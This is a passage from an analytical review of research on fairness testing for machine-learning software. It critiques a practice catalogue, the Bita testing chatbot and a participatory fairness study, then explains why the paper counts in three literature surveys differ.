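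| Stage | Practices | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 3 | 16 |
| Data preparation | 7 | 55 |
| Model building | 4 | 44 |
| Training and testing | 6 | 38 |
| Verification and validation | 5 | 51 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 6 |

Three of the six practices under training and testing are tests in the usual sense: generating sets of test inputs, comparing a model's predictions with expected results, and mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to help find the causes of unfairness. The other three adjust the model's settings or outputs.

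The catalogue also lists some testing under other headings, because Voria and colleagues use a narrower label than Chen and colleagues do. Searching a dataset for discrimination comes under data preparation, and comparing the fairness of two models comes under validation, so a tester who read only the entries for training and testing would miss both. Only six studies deal with maintenance, which fits the shortage of research on testing after release.

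Voria and colleagues illustrate every practice with COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, but the examples often leave out the hardest step. For test oracles, they advise checking that predictions match the expected results regardless of skin colour, but they don't say how a tester would know the right result. For maintenance, they suggest collecting the system's predictions, correcting the ones that are unfair to Black people and retraining the model, but someone would first have to decide which predictions were unfair. The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but a team would need other sources to carry out most of the items. The researchers validated it among themselves and did not try it with practitioners.

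### A chatbot for testers

Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) present Bita, an assistant for testers who know little about machine learning. The tester describes a system in ordinary language. Bita searches a collection of fairness research, then passes the relevant extracts and the tester's request to a language model (ChatGPT or Gemini), which writes the answer.

Bita lists possible sources of bias in a system, reviews a test plan for missing groups or situations, and writes charters for exploratory testing. A charter is a short brief on what a tester should investigate in a session, without step-by-step instructions.

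Johnson and colleagues tried these tasks on two real systems. For a sign-language translator, Bita suggested considering regional dialects and flagged that the test plan included no older signers or variations in signing speed. For a "smart lipstick" application, it suggested tests with different skin tones, asymmetrical faces and people with limited control of their movements, and flagged that the plan did not cover different lighting conditions or cameras.

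These suggestions are sensible, and a tester could use them without installing anything. However, Bita does not run the system under test, so it can help show where to look for a fairness bug but cannot find one. The engineers still need suitable inputs, an oracle and a way to run the tests.

The evaluation is also weak. Johnson and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, and no professional testers took part. They did not count how many suggestions were correct or useful, or compare Bita with an ordinary chatbot without the research collection. In a sample conversation, Bita discusses a loan approval system and then, when the user asks for a review of a test plan, gives advice about an appointment scheduling system. The plan may have concerned a different system, but Johnson and colleagues don't explain the change.

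The comparison of Bita with other tools is unreliable. According to the text, 39 of 42 existing tools detect bias and 14 evaluate tests, but the accompanying table lists 41 tools, of which 22 detect bias and none evaluate tests. The table also marks AIF360 as not detecting bias, although measuring bias is one of that toolkit's purposes. One criterion, having a conversational interface grounded in retrieved research, describes Bita itself. Johnson and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that they need to assess Bita with professional testers.

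### People who don't program

Fairness testing also needs people who aren't engineers. Chen and colleagues want test results that product managers, compliance officers and policymakers can understand. Voria and colleagues recommend interviewing legal experts to establish the requirements, and de Souza Santos and colleagues call for cooperation with affected communities. But a compliance officer who can't program could not use any of the five tools that Nguyen and colleagues got to work. Few studies address software planning, the stage at which such people could contribute most. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, only seven address planning, compared with 46 on implementation and 38 on testing.

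*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people subject to automated decisions can define their own fairness tests. The researchers recruited 18 people with no training in AI and showed them a credit-rating model trained on the German Credit data. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then described eight standard fairness measures, and participants turned their ideas into precise criteria using a prototype with menus instead of code. Participants also set the largest departure they would accept from each criterion, usually no more than 20%.

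The participants produced 47 criteria:

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| One of the standard measures | 15 |
| A combination of standard measures | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| A rule about how the model uses its input fields | 18 |

Three of the six "new" measures used the false negative rate, which here is the share of people with good credit whom the model wrongly rates as bad. Experts would know this standard measure, but the researchers had not shown it to the participants.

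Thirteen participants wanted to protect groups that the law does not usually cover. One wanted equal treatment for people in unskilled jobs, and some wanted to protect people with more than two dependants. Another chose to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, while researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the younger group. Standard tests for sex and race would miss many of these concerns.

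The largest category, rules about input fields, barely appears in the testing literature. Ten of the 18 rules excluded certain fields from training. One participant ruled out gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. An engineer can check such a rule by reading the list of inputs, without running the model. But other fields can act as proxies for an excluded one, so participants who expected exclusion to produce equal outcomes would need a warning.

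Some participants asked for both. One required that changing an applicant's gender alone never change the prediction, and that men and women be equally likely to get a good rating. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so tools that apply one measure at a time would not check this requirement in a single test.

Participants reported a fairly low overall workload, averaging 7 on a 21-point scale, and scored 89% on a quiz about the concepts. But sessions lasted about 95 minutes, and researchers were there to help throughout. The prototype could not express accuracy-based criteria or rules that excluded fields, so the researchers wrote code for these during the sessions. This affected about 13 of the 47 criteria, judging by the published counts. The study shows that people without technical training can define testable requirements with expert help, but not that they could do so alone.

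The study's setup may have influenced what participants asked for, because the researchers explained which attributes the law protects before asking what fairness meant, and the prototype had a section for rules about input fields. The researchers also recruited only a small sample, through a university. The participants did not have to agree with one another. One accepted that a bank might treat some age groups as riskier, while another wanted to protect both the youngest and the oldest applicants. A bank that consulted its customers would have to decide between such views before it could write a test.

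## How the surveys chose their studies and why their counts differ

A finding such as "only seven of 95 studies address planning" depends on how the surveyors searched for studies and classified them. Chen and colleagues, Nepomuceno and Petrillo, and Soremekun and colleagues all counted papers on fairness in software, but their totals and percentages often differ. Most of the differences come from the surveys' scope, their search dates or their rules for classifying papers.

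### How each team searched

Chen and colleagues searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography that covers preprints as well as journals and conferences. They ran 48 keyword searches, got 7,674 hits and kept 67 papers. They then added 25 papers by snowballing, which means checking the references of the papers already found and the later papers that cite them. They also asked the collected papers' authors to check how the survey described their work, and the replies led to another eight papers.

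Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research, with a single query, "Software AND Fairness", applied to titles, abstracts and keywords in computer science. Screening by title and abstract reduced the 1,722 records to 305. They then applied selection criteria that excluded, among other things, surveys, papers without peer review and papers shorter than eight pages.

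Soremekun and colleagues went through leading conferences and journals in fields from software engineering to computer vision, as well as conferences and workshops on fairness. They also searched three online collections for words such as "bias" and "discrimination". They removed 256 of the 420 papers they found, including surveys, short papers and any that did not treat fairness as part of software engineering.

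| | Soremekun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Nepomuceno and Petrillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All engineering work on fairness | Fairness testing | Solutions to fairness problems |
| Latest search | Early 2022 | Spring 2023 | September 2025 |
| Records found | 420 | 7,674 | 1,722 |
| Kept from the search | 164 | 67 | 87 |
| Added by snowballing | None | 25 | 8 |
| Suggested by authors | None | 8 | None |
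| Total | 164 | 100 | 95 |

The totals are a poor measure of the field's size. The survey with the largest set classifies only 20 of those papers as testing, while the set of 100 is entirely about testing.

Snowballing can show how much a keyword search missed. In the DBLP survey, it supplied 25 of the 92 papers known at that stage. It supplied only eight of 95 in the Scopus survey, but this doesn't show that the first search was thorough, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo accepted a cited paper only if its title, abstract or keywords contained both "software" and "fairness", the same words as in their query. Their snowballing therefore could not find papers that use other words, such as "discrimination in classifiers". *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, which introduced Aequitas, has only "fairness" in its title, so the query would find it only if "software" appeared in its abstract or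 keywords. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's claim that their method captured all pertinent studies is too strong.

### Why an earlier version counted 122 papers

A 2022 version of the survey by Chen and colleagues covered 122 papers. They ran 27 searches on 17 March 2022, got 5,694 hits and kept 59 papers. Snowballing added another 54, and suggestions from authors added nine. One draft gives a total of 113, the count before the authors replied with those suggestions.

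The final version covers fewer papers than the earlier one, even though its search was broader and took place a year later. The likely reason is that it defines testing more narrowly. The earlier version counted any activity designed to reveal fairness bugs, while the final one requires the activity to execute code.

The change also altered the make-up of the collection. Judging by the published percentages, the number of papers from artificial intelligence venues fell from about 66 to 42, while the number from software engineering venues rose from about 36 to 49. Much of this shift between the two versions probably came from the new definition, rather than from software engineers overtaking AI researchers in fairness testing within a year.

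### Group and individual fairness

Chen and colleagues found equal numbers of papers on group and individual fairness, while Nepomuceno and Petrillo found 56 studies on group fairness and 36 on individual fairness. These counts are not directly comparable, because the first team put papers on both kinds of fairness in a separate category and the second counted them under each kind. Counting the first survey's eight such papers under each kind gives 54 out of 100 papers for both group and individual fairness. In the second survey, the shares are 59% for group fairness and 38% for individual fairness, so the surveys' shares are close for group fairness and differ mainly for individual fairness.

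Scope explains much of that difference. More than half of the studies in the Scopus survey try to reduce bias, and researchers usually judge bias-reduction methods by comparing groups. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the studies behind each count, so readers can see how the categories overlap. Group fairness includes 24 of the 29 studies that propose a method or algorithm, but only one of the 13 that propose a testing or verification method. The overall figures therefore give the wrong impression of the testing studies.

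Nepomuceno and Petrillo suggest that group fairness gets more attention because people associate unfairness with large social disparities. That may be true, but their figures can't establish it, since a survey with more test generators and fewer repair methods would probably have found more work on individual fairness. Soremekun and colleagues did find more in software engineering venues, where 42.5% of publications dealt with individual fairness and 35% with group fairness.

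At least ten of the 95 studies appear under both group and individual fairness, so the lists cover at most 84 different studies and leave some without a category. Nepomuceno and Petrillo note that few papers clearly state a definition of fairness, so they often had to infer one from the measures a paper used.

### Causal fairness

The surveys seem to disagree much more about causal fairness. Chen and colleagues classify most test generators as tests of causal fairness, while Nepomuceno and Petrillo count just two studies of it.

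These counts reflect different uses of the term "causal". Soremekun and colleagues list ADF and EIDIG, two of the gradient-based generators, under individual fairness, while Chen and colleagues call them causal. The label doesn't change the kind of test the tools run. Nepomuceno and Petrillo describe causal fairness as accounting for the causal relationships that may lead to biased outcomes. Under that description, simply changing the sex field does not necessarily count as a causal test.

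The survey's own data show that the two-run test is common. Among the existing approaches that the 95 studies mention or use for comparison most often, Aequitas ranks second, with 11 studies, and symbolic generation, ADF and Themis are also in the top ten. All four use this test. The count of two therefore suggests that few of the sampled studies model how a protected attribute affects other features, not that researchers neglect the two-run test.

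In the 2022 version of their survey, Chen and colleagues used "counterfactual fairness" for what the final version calls causal fairness, so a count of "counterfactual" papers from the earlier version would include many that the final version classifies differently.

### White-box testing

Soremekun and colleagues report that researchers hardly use white-box methods, whereas Chen and colleagues classify 47% of the papers they surveyed as white-box. Chen and colleagues count any method that needs the training data as white-box, even if it doesn't use the model's internals.

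Some tools change category under this rule. FairVis, which searches for disadvantaged subgroups, is black-box in one survey and white-box in the other. Parfait-ML, which searches for fairer hyper-parameters, moves from grey-box to white-box because it has to train models on the data.

Soremekun and colleagues give the access level of 24 approaches as examples, classifying 17 as black-box, two as grey-box and five as white-box. Besides FairVis and Parfait-ML, three of the others (LTDD, Fairway and Fair-SMOTE) work by examining the training data. In a rough recount, reclassifying all five tools as white-box raises the white-box total from five to ten, or 42%, close to the 47% in the other survey. The 24 approaches are only a selection, so the match may be partly luck, but the classification rule alone could account for most of the gap.

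The two versions of the survey by Chen and colleagues differ in the same way. In 2022 they classified 27% of 103 papers as white-box, leaving out papers that test data alone. The final version's figure of 47% covers all 100 papers. Tests of training data need that data by definition, so including them raises the white-box share. The later search date may also have added some white-box tools, but the increase does not show that testers gained more access to models.

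Whether a method needs training data or the model's internals matters a great deal to an outside auditor or a company that uses another firm's model, though it may not matter to a bank's own engineers, who have both. Separate counts of the two kinds of method would be more useful to the auditor or the company than either survey's total.

### What the surveys agree on

The surveys agree closely about which data researchers use. The table gives the number of papers in each survey. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for prediction tasks, which can include more than one dataset, while those in the other two columns are for individual datasets.

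| Dataset and task | Chen and colleagues, 100 papers | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 95 papers | Soremekun and colleagues, mainly software engineering papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income | 49 | 48 | 19 |
| German Credit: credit risk | 33 | 37 | 17 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 26 | 30 | 8 |
| Bank Marketing: whether a customer will open a savings deposit | 24 | 27 | 11 |

The Adult data or its task appears in about half of the papers in the first two surveys. The share is probably similar in the third, since Soremekun and colleagues list 42 papers from venues in software engineering, programming languages and security. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent counts would be, because the surveys cover some of the same papers.

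Sex, race and age are the most studied attributes. Of the 100 papers on fairness testing, 89 consider sex or gender, 57 race, ethnicity or skin tone, and 41 age. The next most common attribute, country or nationality, appears in eight. Only three papers consider religion, two disability and two sexual orientation. Soremekun and colleagues also found that gender, race and age were the most common, with 24, 21 and 15 publications respectively.

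The choice of datasets helps explain this. Chen and colleagues list 21 public tabular datasets, and the only protected attributes they give for these are sex, race and age. They list attributes such as religion and sexual orientation only for text datasets. Soremekun and colleagues add that sex and race are easy to change in a table because each has few possible values, while an accent or skin tone is much harder to change. The counts therefore reflect what is convenient to test as well as what researchers consider important.

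#### Types of data

Of the papers Chen and colleagues collected, 55% use tabular data, 24% use text and 24% use images. Speech and recommendation systems account for about 1% each. Some papers use more than one type. In software engineering venues, the shares are 79% for tabular data, 17% for text and 8% for images.

By subtraction, only about a third of the papers from other venues use tabular data, and nearly 40% use images. Fairness testing therefore appears to focus on tabular data mainly in software engineering journals. Soremekun and colleagues report a similar pattern, with 64% of papers using only structured data, 21% only unstructured data such as text or images, and 14% both.

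#### Criticism of the datasets

Soremekun and colleagues object that researchers rely on simple datasets, mostly about finance, and they call for tests on more varied tasks. Nepomuceno and Petrillo warn that a method that works in one domain may fail in another. Chen and colleagues use COMPAS as their example of selection bias. They want shared benchmarks for comparing testing tools, like the collections of known bugs that researchers use for ordinary software.

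Adult, the most popular dataset, is an odd choice for studying decisions because its labels record people's incomes rather than what a bank or employer decided. A model's errors on this task harm nobody directly. Of the 100 papers, 33 deal with credit risk, but only one deals with loan applications themselves, one with admissions and one with hiring. Hiring is among the most studied subjects in discrimination testing on people, so the two literatures offer little evidence about the same decisions.

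Some datasets are also very small. A widely used heart disease dataset has 303 records, too few to test many combinations of attributes. Two studies that name the same dataset may also use different records. Chen and colleagues give the size of Adult as 45,222 records in one version and 48,842 in another, because many researchers remove the 3,620 incomplete records.

### How reliable the figures are

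The raw counts are generally more reliable than the percentages calculated from them. Soremekun and colleagues state in their preprint that fairness-focused venues account for about 6.3% of publications, but they also report that one such conference, FAccT, accounts for 9.8%. The 6.3% seems to be a share of venues, since it matches four of 64. Fairness-focused venues published 29 of the 164 papers, or 18%.

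A similar problem affects their statement that more than half (52%) of software engineering papers use one of the four most popular datasets. In their figures, these four account for 55 of 105 dataset uses, which is 52%. But one paper can use several datasets, so the share of papers may be quite different. These slips don't undermine the main finding that a few datasets dominate, but the percentages can't be quoted as shares of papers.

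Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the studies in most categories, which makes their counts easier to check. A few lists differ from the stated total by one study, which makes no practical difference. They classify 45 of 95 studies as "post-processing" and infer that researchers often intervene after training. The term usually means adjusting a trained model's outputs, but they apply it to anything done after training, including tests. Ten of their 13 studies on testing and verification methods are in this category, so the figure is too high as a measure of interest in correcting outputs.

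Both larger teams tried to limit classification mistakes. Soremekun and colleagues had at least one other researcher check each paper's category, and Chen and colleagues asked the surveyed papers' authors to check the descriptions of their work. These checks can catch a misread paper, but they don't resolve disagreements about what a category should include.

### What a count can show about a gap

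A low count may mean that researchers have neglected a subject. It may also mean that they use different words for it, that they publish in places the search did not cover, or that the survey put their papers under another heading.

Soremekun and colleagues surveyed software engineering research and put only two papers in their auditing category, while Bandy's review of audits, published a year earlier, covered 62. Most auditors do not describe their work as software engineering, so a search limited to that field will miss their papers.

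Soremekun and colleagues also found no software engineering papers on sequential fairness, which concerns how today's decisions affect later data and decisions. But they cite a machine-learning literature review on the subject, so the gap is in software engineering, where researchers could start by adapting existing methods.

Vocabulary can change when a field appears to have started. Nepomuceno and Petrillo place the first studies explicitly on software fairness around 2017. Chen and colleagues, in the 2022 version of their survey, trace the subject to 2008, when Finkelstein and colleagues studied fairness in software requirements and Pedreschi and colleagues searched decision records for discriminatory rules.

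Classification can also hide work. Chen and colleagues listed DeepFAIT under another of its functions and overlooked its adequacy measures.

Surveyors could estimate how many papers they have missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The first search found 30 of the second's 50 papers, or 60%. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, there are about 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, so about 20 are missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches are more likely to find well-known papers, as they probably would be.

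A claim that no research exists on a topic is more convincing when people have looked for it under several names and in several fields. The claim that there are no fairness tests for machine-learning frameworks has some support of this kind, because the researchers who checked the survey by Chen and colleagues pointed out other missing papers but none on this topic. A single later paper could still disprove it. By contrast, the small number of papers on speech mostly reflects where software engineers have worked, since speech researchers have their own literature on fairness.

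A high paper count does not show that a problem is nearly solved. Nearly half of the papers on fairness testing test models that predict income, but another result on the Adult income data adds little to what a bank needs to know about its own applicants.
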